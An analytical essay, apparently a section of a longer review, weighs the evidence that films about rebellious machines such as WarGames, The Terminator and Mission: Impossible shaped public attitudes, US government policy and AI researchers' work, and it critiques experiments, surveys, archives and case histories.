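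Of the participants who were told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, and 79% of those given a neutral description believed that. Only 44% of those told that it was malicious believed it. If decades of HAL and Skynet had left people ready to think the worst of any machine, more of them should have believed the malicious description. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, thinks the warning may have made people more suspicious in general. They may also have reasoned that a university was unlikely to give them a truly malicious therapist.

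Those percentages complicate the result about tone. MIT News sometimes describes the change in tone according to what the researchers had told people and sometimes according to what people believed, but the researchers randomized only what they told people. They measured belief after the conversation, so a bad conversation could have led someone to believe the chatbot was malicious. Comparing everyone who was told the chatbot was malicious with everyone who was told it was caring avoids this problem, even though more than half of the first group didn't believe what they were told.

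GPT-3 is also an old model. Developers have since put far more work into post-training, partly to keep assistants polite with hostile users, so today's chatbots may react less to a suspicious tone. Or they may react more, since they are better at picking up what a user expects. Finding out would require repeating the experiment, which would be fairly inexpensive.

### Why the famous films are the hardest to test

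None of these experiments randomly assigned people to watch a machine-revolt film and then asked them about AI. Bode et al. (2024) wrote in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers still knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think. More recent research on science fiction often addresses other questions. OnFiction's *Does Being Exposed to Science Fiction Affect Your Moral Imagination and Creativity?* (2025), for example, examines whether unfamiliar worlds stretch people's moral thinking or just tire them out.

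One difficulty is finding people who haven't seen the films. Appel and colleagues had to exclude only six of their 65 students for knowing one of the films, because they had chosen two fairly obscure ones. With *The Terminator* they might have had to exclude nearly everyone, since even people who have never watched it know the robot and the catchphrase. Using an unknown film about a killer machine would avoid this problem, but the experiment could measure only the effect of one more such film on people who already know others.

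Time is a bigger obstacle. An experiment can follow people for two weeks, as Appel's did, or perhaps for a few months, but cultivation is supposed to take many years. In principle, a researcher could randomly assign some families to watch a machine-revolt film every month and others to watch something else. But the children in the second group would still hear about Skynet from friends, jokes and the news, and the two groups would become more alike the longer the experiment went on.

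Even that experiment would reveal little about engineers. Suppose somebody had shown *WarGames* to a thousand randomly chosen twelve-year-olds in 1983 and a comedy to a thousand others. Forty years later, each group might include a handful of people who had worked on AI, far too few to compare. Appel and colleagues recognise that films could influence both inventors and the public, but they chose to study the public. They write that there are plenty of anecdotes about films influencing inventors but little systematic evidence.

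## Case histories from governments and campaigns

Researchers can't run experiments on how films affect presidents, but governments keep dated records, so historians can compare what officials did before and after a president saw a film. *WarGames* is the best-documented case. In the usual account, which is mostly accurate, Ronald Reagan watched the film, asked his generals a question, and the United States got its first real policy on computer security. However, officials and legislators were already working on the problem when the film came out.

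### How *WarGames* reached the president

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, took advice from people who knew how insecure computers were. One was Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did a lot of work for the military. Lasker recalls in MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that Ware told him an outsider could get into the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks. Ware said staff often left a way in so they could work from home at weekends, although NORAD claimed its machines had no contact with the outside world.

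Lasker also got the film to Reagan. The Reagans had often come to dinner at his parents' house when he was a child, and shortly before the release he saw Nancy Reagan's motorcade on a California freeway and signalled that he would call her. The next day he arranged with her office to show the film at Camp David, the president's country retreat. Reagan saw it there on 4 June 1983, a day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press officer who was there, remembers that the room was silent at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen.

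The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and members of Congress, Reagan put down his notes, recounted the film's plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like that was possible. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan (2016), a journalist who used interviews and papers from Reagan's presidential library, writes that the question led to a series of memos and studies. They ended 15 months later, on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

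Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham supplied the answer and later took charge of drafting the directive, which makes Kaplan's account more convincing than the dates alone would. But Latham presumably knew about the problem already, since he answered quickly, so the film's role was to make the president want to hear about it.

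Reagan gave his reasons in the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). He said that telephone networks and computers were merging, that foreign states were already exploiting weaknesses in them, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. He ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, and he authorized the NSA director to examine government systems and approve security standards.

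The government acted on the part of *WarGames* in which a boy dials into a military computer. Nothing in the published text deals with a computer that might start a war by itself, which is what makes the film a machine-revolt story.

### What would have happened without it

NSDD-145 replaced a 1977 Carter administration directive on protecting telecommunications. The CIA has released an early draft of the replacement, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with an official's cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a small group to rewrite the 1977 directive. The group first met on 29 August, and its members received a draft from the NSA. Neither the released draft nor the note mentions *WarGames* or Reagan's question.

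The dates still fit Kaplan's account well. The group met about eleven weeks after Vessey gave his answer, and the official says that including computers significantly changed the policy's scope. The new element in the draft was therefore computers, which Reagan had asked about.

But the NSA had its own reasons to want this. The draft expanded the agency's role, which the official calls controversial. The NSA already protected telephone lines, and more and more computers were sending data over them, so it didn't need to get the idea of protecting computers from a film.

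Officials would probably have extended the 1977 directive to computers even without *WarGames*, though perhaps later and with less high-level support. A memo from that summer giving the president's question as the reason for the working group would greatly strengthen the case that the film had an influence, while an NSA request from a few months earlier would weaken it about as much.

Ware contributed to both the film and the policy debate. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who specialises in technology and privacy, told MEL Magazine that the Defense Department had ignored Ware's warnings for years, until one came back to it through Hollywood and Reagan. David Kirby calls it the "WarGames effect" when scientists help make a frightening film so that people will take a problem seriously. "Ignored" is probably too strong, since the department had a computer security centre by the autumn of 1983. Still,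 an expert's warning may well reach a president faster through a film than through a government department.

Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies, and says Reagan watched them for entertainment. But Weinberg is talking about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, on which Reagan had held firm views for years, and he agrees that Reagan brought up *WarGames* after seeing it. A film can have an effect this way without changing a president's mind, if it leads him to ask a question in front of people whose job is to answer it.

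The effect was also smaller than the story suggests. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that official interest "lapsed again" after Reagan's question. In Congress, the Texas Democrat Jack Brooks objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers and wrote a law that took that power away. David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers largely modelled their hero, claims a much bigger effect. He says both superpowers disconnected more of their weapons systems after the film and the world became safer. If he is right, *WarGames* was a self-defeating prophecy, but he gives no evidence.

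### The film in Congress

Bankston thinks *WarGames* also led to the first federal law against hacking. He says that members of Congress watched clips from it in committee hearings and that someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

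Legislators did watch the clips, but they had taken up computer crime long before:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Carter's government issues its directive on protecting telecommunications |
| 23 September 1982 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on a bill against computer crime |
| 3 February 1983 | Congress's research service finishes a 241-page report on computer security |
| 3 June 1983 | *WarGames* opens |
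| 8 June 1983 | Reagan asks Vessey his question |
| 29 August 1983 | Officials meet to rewrite the 1977 directive |
| 26 September 1983 | Another House subcommittee begins hearings on computer security |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |
| 12 October 1984 | The first federal law aimed directly at computer abuse takes effect |

The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing held in 1982, more than eight months before *WarGames* was released. The film can't have put computer crime on the agenda, though it may have helped to get a bill passed after years of discussion. According to Podgor's *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, the resulting law was so narrow that Congress soon had to amend it.

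A real case was also in the news. The 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who named themselves after their telephone area code, had been breaking into government and company computers, and one of them testified on the first day of the 1983 hearings. The subcommittee's report on those hearings, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984), credits press coverage of the group with drawing attention to weak security. Congress might well have held the same hearings if *WarGames* had never existed. But newspapers may have been so interested in the 414s because so many people had just seen a film about a teenage hacker, and no document is likely to separate the film's effect from that of the real case.

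The subcommittee also thought that the press paid too much attention to hackers and other intruders, when the greatest threat came from employees who had permission to use the computers. *WarGames* is about an intruder, and a film about a dishonest employee would have been harder to sell. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of narrowed attention, but in this case the legislators noticed it and recommended better vetting and training for federal workers.

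Ware also testified at these hearings, on 24 October 1983, and said that computer security had been a professional concern for about fifteen years. The following year's presidential directive matched the subcommittee's main recommendations, according to GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors. The White House and Congress had both listened to experts who had reached their conclusions without the film.

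### Biden and the Entity

There is much less evidence for a similar story about Joe Biden. He signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That day, Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, reported for the Associated Press that he had spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. In the opening minutes of that film, which precedes *The Final Reckoning*, the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, who had watched it with Biden, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

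The claim grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club went further with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*. Both articles quote the same remark by Reed, who was clearly half joking and implied that Biden had been worried before the film started.

Biden was already concerned about AI before the film opened in July 2023. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, Biden had put Reed in charge of AI strategy by that spring, and Reed was already inviting outside experts to the White House to discuss the dangers. In June, Biden told a meeting of campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings before the order.

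Boak and O'Brien also give more ordinary reasons for the order's contents. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software can copy a voice from a three-second recording. He worried that criminals would use cloned voices to cheat older people, so he made labeling AI-generated material a priority. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. Trade unions and civil rights groups wanted protection against harms AI was already causing, such as mistaken arrests after facial recognition errors.

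The part of Biden's order closest to *Mission: Impossible* required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, but this built on promises the companies had already made voluntarily. Reagan asked a question after seeing a film, and the man who answered it wrote the policy. Reed mentions no question or instruction from Biden after the film. It may have added a little urgency, but there is no sign that the order would have been different without it.

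Whatever the film contributed didn't last long. In January 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported on the first three months of work under the order. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Presidents can revoke their predecessors' executive orders, so a film's influence on policy through one president may end when a successor disagrees.

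### The campaign that tried to keep the Terminator out

In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Charli Carpenter argues that it was mostly journalists and opponents who brought up machine-revolt films in the debate over killer robots, although the campaigners for a ban had the clearest reason to use them. The article describes much of what she saw while researching a paper published in 2016, for which she interviewed leading figures in the movement and attended its main events. Carpenter also ran a survey experiment with Kevin Young, which found that the phrase "killer robots" made no detectable difference to public opinion.

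Carpenter's best example is a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, where delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons. She attended, and she reports that no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the debate. They talked about the laws of war and whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian. The speakers who did refer to science fiction wanted to dismiss the campaigners. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of demonising the weapons. The press then covered the meeting with headlines about Judgment Day and a still from *RoboCop*.

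Films may have delayed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which started only in 2013. By 2007, journalists were already using the Terminator and the Cylons to illustrate articles about military robots. A group of scientists and philosophers worried about such weapons asked established disarmament organisations for help, but the organisations refused. According to Carpenter, the organisations were afraid that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears.

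The films made the subject embarrassing, so these organisations stayed away, which is nearly the opposite of the usual claim that the films frightened people into acting. Organisations turn down causes for many reasons, including money, and one that later joined the campaign might prefer to remember its hesitation as a worry about image. But there is written evidence of the worry from the time, in an early statement where campaigners answered people who might dismiss military robots as science fiction.

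The campaigners eventually chose the name "killer robots" because they expected people to make the link to science fiction anyway. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter it was better to get science fiction out of the way by mentioning it, then move on to the real world. The campaigners adopted a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham and avoided menacing red eyes in the logo. In reports for governments, they used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said they had stated plainly in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator.

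Carpenter's account slightly understates the campaign's own use of films. She correctly points out that editors, not campaigners, usually choose the headlines on opinion articles. But the bibliography of her 2016 paper includes two pieces that Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's own website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" on that of Human Rights Watch. So Wareham was willing to use a film when it suited her. Campaigners would tend to play this down in interviews, since they had good reason to present themselves as sober experts. Carpenter's own observations in Geneva are stronger evidence than the interviews.

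Carpenter also suspected that people were already uneasy about machines that kill and picked the story that fitted. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), she observes that American films and series contain all sorts of armed robots, many of them on our side, and asks why everyone refers to the uprising instead. She has little evidence for her explanation, but it is a real possibility. If she is right, the same unease could produce both a ban campaign and the popularity of *Terminator* references, which would make the films look influential even if they weren't.

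*Friday Nerd Blegging* describes a use of science fiction unrelated to persuasion. People on opposite sides of the weapons debate joked with each other about science fiction, which made the argument somewhat less heated and reminded them that they had the same tastes.

### Terminators at the Pentagon

Military officials also talk about these films, and they don't all draw the same lesson. Reynolds (2023) collected examples in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American military, described a "Terminator conundrum". He asked what would happen when a machine that could kill people also had artificial intelligence, and how anyone would know what it was thinking. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was more worried about falling behind. He asked how the United States should respond if its rivals built Terminators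 that made decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad.

In Work's question, the danger is that somebody else will have the machine first, whereas in the film the mistake is building it at all. Once people imagine a war in which one side has Terminators, few people want to be on the other side, so a machine-revolt plot can become an argument for developing such machines. Reynolds thinks this is a serious risk.

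He mainly argues that such talk hides what armies do with AI. While people imagine a metal skeleton with red eyes, the military is buying software that sorts drone footage and intelligence reports and helps officers decide what to attack. His examples include Project Maven, an American programme for analysing data with AI, and Palantir, a company that said its software was helping to choose targets in Ukraine. Such software can kill people without escaping anyone's control, for example if it wrongly marks a building as a weapons store and a tired officer approves the strike.

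Reynolds is clearly right that the films are a poor guide to this kind of danger, but he has less evidence that they cause people to overlook it. His examples show that officials mention the Terminator. He doesn't compare them with officials who don't, or show that anyone neglected a targeting system because of a film. Work is an awkward example for this argument. He talked about Terminators but also set up Project Maven in 2017, so he evidently still noticed the uses of dull software.

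Films may affect the public differently, since most people never see a procurement plan and a newspaper has room for only one picture. A fair test would compare news coverage of similar military programmes to see whether articles featuring a Terminator explained less about how the software worked. Reynolds also accepts that fiction can help analysts imagine situations they would otherwise miss.

### Whether films push governments towards bans

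Some opponents of strict AI laws cite the films in a legal argument. They say that decades of films about murderous computers have led audiences to view AI negatively, and that governments should correct for that influence before adopting measures against dangerous AI, such as a pause by the industry, a moratorium imposed by law, or a new agency to license advanced systems. They add that a "temporary" pause might be hard to lift because people tend to stick with existing arrangements, and that licensing could slow innovation and reduce competition.

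The first step of the argument depends on research into how stories affect audiences, and that research is too weak to support it. Surveys of science fiction viewers have produced conflicting results and can't rule out self-selection. Nobody has yet shown a machine-revolt film to randomly chosen people and then asked them about a moratorium.

Even if the films make people afraid, that fear doesn't necessarily lead to pauses and licences. Governments already license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations, so a legislator who proposes the same for AI may simply be copying existing practice. Reagan's government responded to *WarGames* with security standards, and Biden's order, whether or not a film influenced it, included test reports and labels for fake images. Neither president ordered a pause or set up a licensing agency for AI.

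It is also unclear which way anyone should correct for the films' influence. Films about robot uprisings might lead one legislator to overrate the danger and another to laugh at the word "Terminator" and underrate it, as the disarmament organisations feared people would. The point about temporary measures is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with films, and it applies just as well to having no rules, since unlicensed AI will also be hard to change if people get used to it.

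The political scientist Daniel Drezner offers a more sympathetic explanation for these references. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, he writes that experts and ordinary citizens both rely on the availability heuristic when they face a new problem, and turn to fiction because history contains few comparable events. This is especially true of technologies that might end the world, since no such catastrophe has happened. Telling officials to forget about Skynet won't help much unless they have a better comparison for AI. Biden was thinking of one, social media, when he told his staff that they couldn't move at the normal pace of government.

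## Interviews with AI researchers and counts of their papers

For their pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at the University of Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They concluded that literature plays a role in what researchers work on, why they chose the field, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine the societies their work could lead to.

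### What the twenty researchers said

There is little evidence that stories give engineers things to build. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives two examples from the interviews. A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) influenced his team's work when it came out. He said the team already had its research ideas, but the book made them think about a cooler interface. Another researcher, who works on affective computing (programs that recognise or respond to emotions), said Agatha Christie's detective novels had improved her understanding of how people behave. Dillon doesn't report how many of the twenty interviewees thought a book had affected what they worked on.

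Dillon is sceptical of the famous cases. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although people often say he invented it in a story. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky spent six months with scientists at an American national laboratory trying to build the space lift from Clarke's fiction, but they failed. She thinks that claims of direct influence are very rare, and that many of them prove unfounded when somebody checks.

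In *Neuromancer*, an AI hires criminals to help it escape the legal limits on its intelligence, and it succeeds, but the researcher recalled the interface instead. Dillon also mentions Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) as an influence on people who work on virtual reality. Its heroes fight a forgotten government program that is trying to take over the world's computers. In both cases, engineers seem to have borrowed the virtual world and ignored the dangerous AI, much as David Kirby thinks audiences did with *The Lawnmower Man*.

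The clearest example about careers is a researcher who named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in those stories. Asimov disliked the Frankenstein plot, so this is poor evidence that machine-revolt plots attract people to AI. (Calvin does spend much of her career working out why a robot is misbehaving, which isn't so far from what AI safety researchers do.)

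Fiction may also affect who feels they belong in a laboratory. A major British AI research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that such shared tastes help some people fit in and keep others out, particularly if the favourite books are mostly by white British and American men, as the interviews suggest.

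Frightening stories came up mainly when researchers talked about explaining their work. Many discussed tales such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, which they have to know because the public knows them. Some use these tales as a starting point for explaining why real research is nothing like them. Dillon says that such stories sometimes influence the researchers too, but she gives no example of anyone starting or dropping a project because a story had frightened them.

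The examples about ethics and the future have even less to do with killer robots. One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another thought *Madame Bovary* had made them more self-aware about ethics. Researchers cited Kim Stanley Robinson's novels about settling Mars as pictures of a future society, along with Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent machines look after people who no longer need to work. If many AI researchers imagine the future this way, fiction could be making them more hopeful than the public, but twenty interviews are too few to establish that.

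Twenty people are enough to show that a kind of influence exists, but not how common it is. Dillon says the six categories need testing on more people. People who never read novels may have been less likely to agree to an interview about reading, and anyone recalling a childhood book may credit it for a choice they would have made anyway. The study also has no comparison group. It would be useful to interview people who loved the Susan Calvin stories at the same age but went into other work, such as tax law.

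### A larger survey of astronomers

Astronomers have answered a similar question in larger numbers. In *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, Stanway (2022) describes a poster she put up at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting, which asked people to show with a sticker whether they loved or loathed science fiction and whether it had influenced their "career or life choices". Of the 239 who responded, 93% were interested in science fiction and 69% said it had influenced them. Stanway calls this strong statistical evidence that science fiction plays a role in people becoming astronomers.

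The poster survey is strong evidence that many astronomers like science fiction, but weaker evidence that it influenced their careers. The question covered any life choice, so someone who had met their husband at a *Star Trek* convention could honestly say yes. The rest of the poster was about science fiction, which probably attracted fans. Another 404 people attended in person without leaving a sticker. If science fiction had influenced none of them, the share answering yes would fall from 69% to 26%.

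In an earlier survey in Stanway's own research group, several colleagues told her that their interest in science came before their interest in science fiction. One said science fiction appealed to the same sense of wonder they had felt when reading books about the planets at age five. Someone like that might have become an astronomer without ever seeing *Star Trek*.

Stanway also describes a survey of 575 people who liked both science and the television series *Doctor Who*. At least three quarters of those who answered the question said the series had made no difference to their career or education. Part of the contrast must come from the question's wording and from asking about only one series. But only 35% of these fans worked in science, so the survey included many people who enjoyed the stories and then did something else. Stanway's poster and Dillon's interviews both leave such people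 out. A good survey of AI engineers would include them, preferably by questioning students before they choose a career and again ten years later.

### How often science fiction appears in computing papers

Papers have an advantage over interviews because they date from the time of the research. CHI is a leading conference on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched the full text of 5,812 papers from CHI's main proceedings for "science fiction" and five other spellings. The term appeared in 83 papers (1.4%), and 51 of those used it only once.

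They read the 83 papers and judged the references in 31 of them irrelevant. Some of these references came from study participants saying what kind of book or film they liked. Of the remaining 52 papers, under 1% of the total, 21 named a particular work or author, and only ten were mainly about AI or how people deal with robots.

In at least one of the 52 papers, researchers credit a novel with inspiring their invention. In 2008, Niklas Elmqvist and colleagues presented a way of folding the space on a screen so that someone looking at a large map, say, can see two distant places side by side. They wrote that the inspiration was Frank Herbert's *Dune*, where spaceships travel by folding space. The idea for their computer program thus came from a novel about a society that bans computers.

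In other papers, the fiction seems more decorative. A 2009 paper on disagreements between people and computer agents takes its title from HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut and mentions HAL and Asimov to introduce the subject. The researchers could presumably have done the same work without either. In another study, 22 people who had attended a match of the board game Go between a human and a machine were asked what the term AI brought to mind. Most described science fiction films, and they named Skynet and HAL. *The Terminator* appears in that paper because it was on the public's mind, so its inclusion doesn't show whether it inspired the researchers.

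Jordan and colleagues sorted the papers by subject rather than by what the fiction contributed, so their figures don't show how many of the 52 resemble the *Dune* example. Their search also missed any paper that mentions the Terminator but never uses the words "science fiction". They suspect that explicit references are only a fraction of the influence, and they may be right, since a researcher who got an idea from a film might prefer not to admit it in a serious journal. But the count could also exaggerate the influence, because a researcher can easily mention HAL in an introduction even if the film had no effect on the work. Interviewing the researchers would help, and Jordan (2018) listed such interviews as future work in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*.

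References to science fiction seem to be getting more common. Of the 52 papers, 37 date from 2010 or later. However, the researchers had not yet compared these counts with the number of papers published each year, so some of the increase may come from the conference growing.

Jordan (2019), in *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, extended the work to IEEE Xplore, a large online library of engineering and computing papers. He found 1,647 that mentioned science fiction, took a random sample of 500, and had a second person check his judgements on 125 of them. He again concluded that science fiction is a niche topic in computer science. (Jordan and Silva (2022), in *Charting Science Fiction in Computer Science Literature*, present an analysis of 500 papers from the same library with the same main findings, so it would be a mistake to count it as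 independent confirmation.)

References to films outnumbered references to books in this sample, and HAL was among the characters named most often. The most common reason for mentioning science fiction was to bring inspiration and new ideas into the paper. But most of the references were in opinion pieces, and someone can draw inspiration from HAL for an opinion piece without building anything, so these counts don't show that films inspire inventions.

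### More films and more research

In *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, Mateo Sanguino (2025) compared yearly totals instead of asking individual researchers or reading their papers. Psychologists use the term "Pygmalion effect" for the way a teacher's high expectations can improve a pupil's results. Mateo Sanguino suggests that films do something similar for AI by raising society's expectations, which then attract money and attention to the research.

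He found 415 films on IMDb in which AI is central to the story, and 484,537 computing and engineering publications about AI in Scopus, a database of academic work. He compared the number of films released each year since 1950 with the number of publications. The two were closely related, with an R² of 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a straight line fits the data perfectly.

Almost any two things that grow over the same period will give a high R². If a city gains ten coffee shops and a hundred yoga students every year, a graph of one against the other is a straight line with an R² of 1, even if neither affects the other. Both may have grown because the city was getting richer. Since 1950, the world has gained many more scientists and journals, and probably more films of every kind. Better computers could also have encouraged engineers and screenwriters separately. R² is the same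 whichever way round the comparison goes, so 0.843 would equally support the claim that research causes films.

A more useful check is whether the two totals still move together when one of them stops growing. Mateo Sanguino gives the figures for eight recent years:

| Year | AI publications | AI films |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21,175 | 17 |
| 2018 | 22,184 | 26 |
| 2019 | 22,277 | 28 |
| 2020 | 26,424 | 26 |
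| 2021 | 29,922 | 27 |
| 2022 | 34,816 | 19 |
| 2023 | 43,111 | 24 |
| 2024 | 51,246 | 15 |

Between 2019 and 2024, publications more than doubled while the number of films fell by nearly half. Over the eight years, the correlation between the two is about −0.5. Eight years are too few to show that films discourage research, and the pandemic probably disrupted film-making. But the boom in research evidently didn't depend on a growing number of films.

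Comparing films and papers from the same year would also miss slower kinds of influence. If a film makes a ten-year-old want to build robots, her first paper will appear perhaps fifteen years later. At most, the comparison could detect a quick effect, such as a film making investors enthusiastic.

Comparing countries does not support the theory either. North America contributed to 66% of the films but only 32% of the publications, while Asia contributed to 18% of the films and 47% of the publications. Mateo Sanguino found no significant relationship between a country's films and its research, and suggests that this is because ideas about AI circulate worldwide. He could be right, since engineers in China can also watch American films such as *The Matrix*. However, the comparison is a weak test of the theory, because he would presumably also have counted a strong relationship as support.

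He also used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of a second series beyond what the second's own past values allow. Using the eight years in the table, he reports that publications predict the number of films two years later. If films shaped research, films should predict publications, but he gives no result for that direction.

Even the result he does report is very weak. A two-year delay leaves only six years to predict, and the standard equation has five adjustable numbers, so it can fit nearly anything. He puts the probability of getting such a result by chance at practically zero, but he used a version of the test that is reliable only for long series. For the one-year delay, he used a version that allows for small samples. Converting the two-year result to that version gives a probability of about 28%.

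Mateo Sanguino acknowledges that none of this proves causation, and that money and competition between countries also affect research, but in his conclusion he still writes of expectations in films driving investment. He also counted every film in which AI is central, including *Her* and *Robot & Frank*, so even a sound result would not have been specifically about films in which machines revolt.

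### Herbert Simon's library

Archives are a better check on what scientists remember about their reading. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), one of the founders of AI, left a very large archive. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) examined about 37,000 documents from Simon's papers and about 450 books from his library, using computer searches and close reading.

The influences Wiscomb found were ancient Greek and Roman tragedies, not science fiction. Simon read, loved and translated these plays, and Wiscomb argues that they helped to form the picture of a human being in his first book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of how people in organisations make decisions. Simon then carried this picture over into the Logic Theorist, a mid-1950s program that proved theorems in logic and is often called the first AI program. If Wiscomb is right, stories without machines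 influenced an AI system through its designer's idea of how people think. An interviewer who asked Simon which stories had inspired his program might never have heard about this, and a search of his papers for "science fiction" would have missed it.

Wiscomb also describes Simon discussing free will with the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. They met in 1970, about fifteen years after the Logic Theorist, so the conversation can't have influenced that program. Simon might easily have mixed up the order in an interview decades later, but dated letters and manuscripts make such mistakes easier to catch.

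An archive still can't show what Simon would have built if he had never read a tragedy. He also trained as a political scientist, which may have shaped his view of how people make decisions more than any play did. He was unusually well read, so literature may have influenced other AI pioneers much less. The method also works better for books than for films. Simon's books were still on his shelves when he died, but an engineer who saw *Colossus* at the cinema in 1970 probably kept no record of it.

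## Case histories from engineers and AI companies

Engineers and company founders often name a film when they explain what they are building. They usually do this in public, so their statements can be dated, and a remark made before a product existed is better evidence of influence than one made the week it launched. In most of the famous cases, the engineers already had the idea, and the film helped them describe it or raise money for it.

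### Two films and the companies that followed them

Virtual reality was more than twenty years old when *The Lawnmower Man* came out in 1992. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the technology grew out of research on three-dimensional graphics and vehicle simulators in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Computer History Museum owns a headset that Ivan Sutherland's team at Harvard built in the 1960s. The film's director, Brett Leonard, heard about virtual reality from friends who worked in computing in California. When some producers offered him a very short Stephen King story about a man who controls a lawnmower with his mind, he told them it wasn't enough for a film and suggested virtual reality, and King's story became a single scene.

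Kirby, who interviewed Leonard in 2009, lists some of the experts Leonard talked to, including the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The film-makers also toured computer companies, and a meeting at Apple gave them the idea of having their main character, Jobe, scan information at enormous speed.

Leonard says the film's success helped him raise venture capital for L-Squared Entertainment, an interactive entertainment company. In 1998 he directed a 3-D dinosaur film for IMAX cinemas, which he considers about as close to virtual reality as a film with a story could get. That is a modest result if the earlier film is supposed to have advanced a technology. By Kirby's figures, that film had taken $150 million on a budget of about $10 million, and investors might have backed its director whatever its subject.

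The film may still have made the public keener on virtual reality. TechRadar's *The director of Lawnmower Man on the past, present and fantastic future* calls it the film everyone used to think of when virtual reality came up. But people could have remembered the film without wanting the technology, and Kirby's evidence for the demand is a 1992 magazine article and Leonard's own account, with no surveys or sales figures.

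Kirby has a stronger case in *Minority Report* (2002), in which a detective sorts through images on a large screen by moving his hands in the air. The film's designers found the idea at the MIT Media Lab, where John Underkoffler had just finished a PhD on interactive technologies, and they hired him as their main science adviser. He treated the prop as a research project and invented a language of gestures, borrowing from sign language, police teams, air traffic controllers and hand signs for musical notes. He also made a dictionary and training videos for it, although only a small part appears on screen.

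Underkoffler, the science advisor on *Minority Report*, persuaded the director, Steven Spielberg, to include a mistake. While the detective is working, somebody offers him a hand, and when he reaches out to shake it, all his data slides into a corner of the screen. The apparent fault shows the audience that the screen responds to every movement, whereas the usual worry about such devices was that they wouldn't be sensitive enough. In GamesBeat's *Minority Report science advisor builds the most awesome conference room*, Underkoffler recalls that Spielberg wanted a completely believable 2054.

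After the film, companies and individuals asked Underkoffler whether the interface was real, and offered to pay him to build it if it wasn't. He told Kirby in 2005 that these approaches led to funding for his company, Oblong Industries. Oblong built a working version, and the defence company Raytheon then hired it to develop the interface for the American military. The press reported Raytheon's involvement that year, so that claim doesn't depend on his memory.

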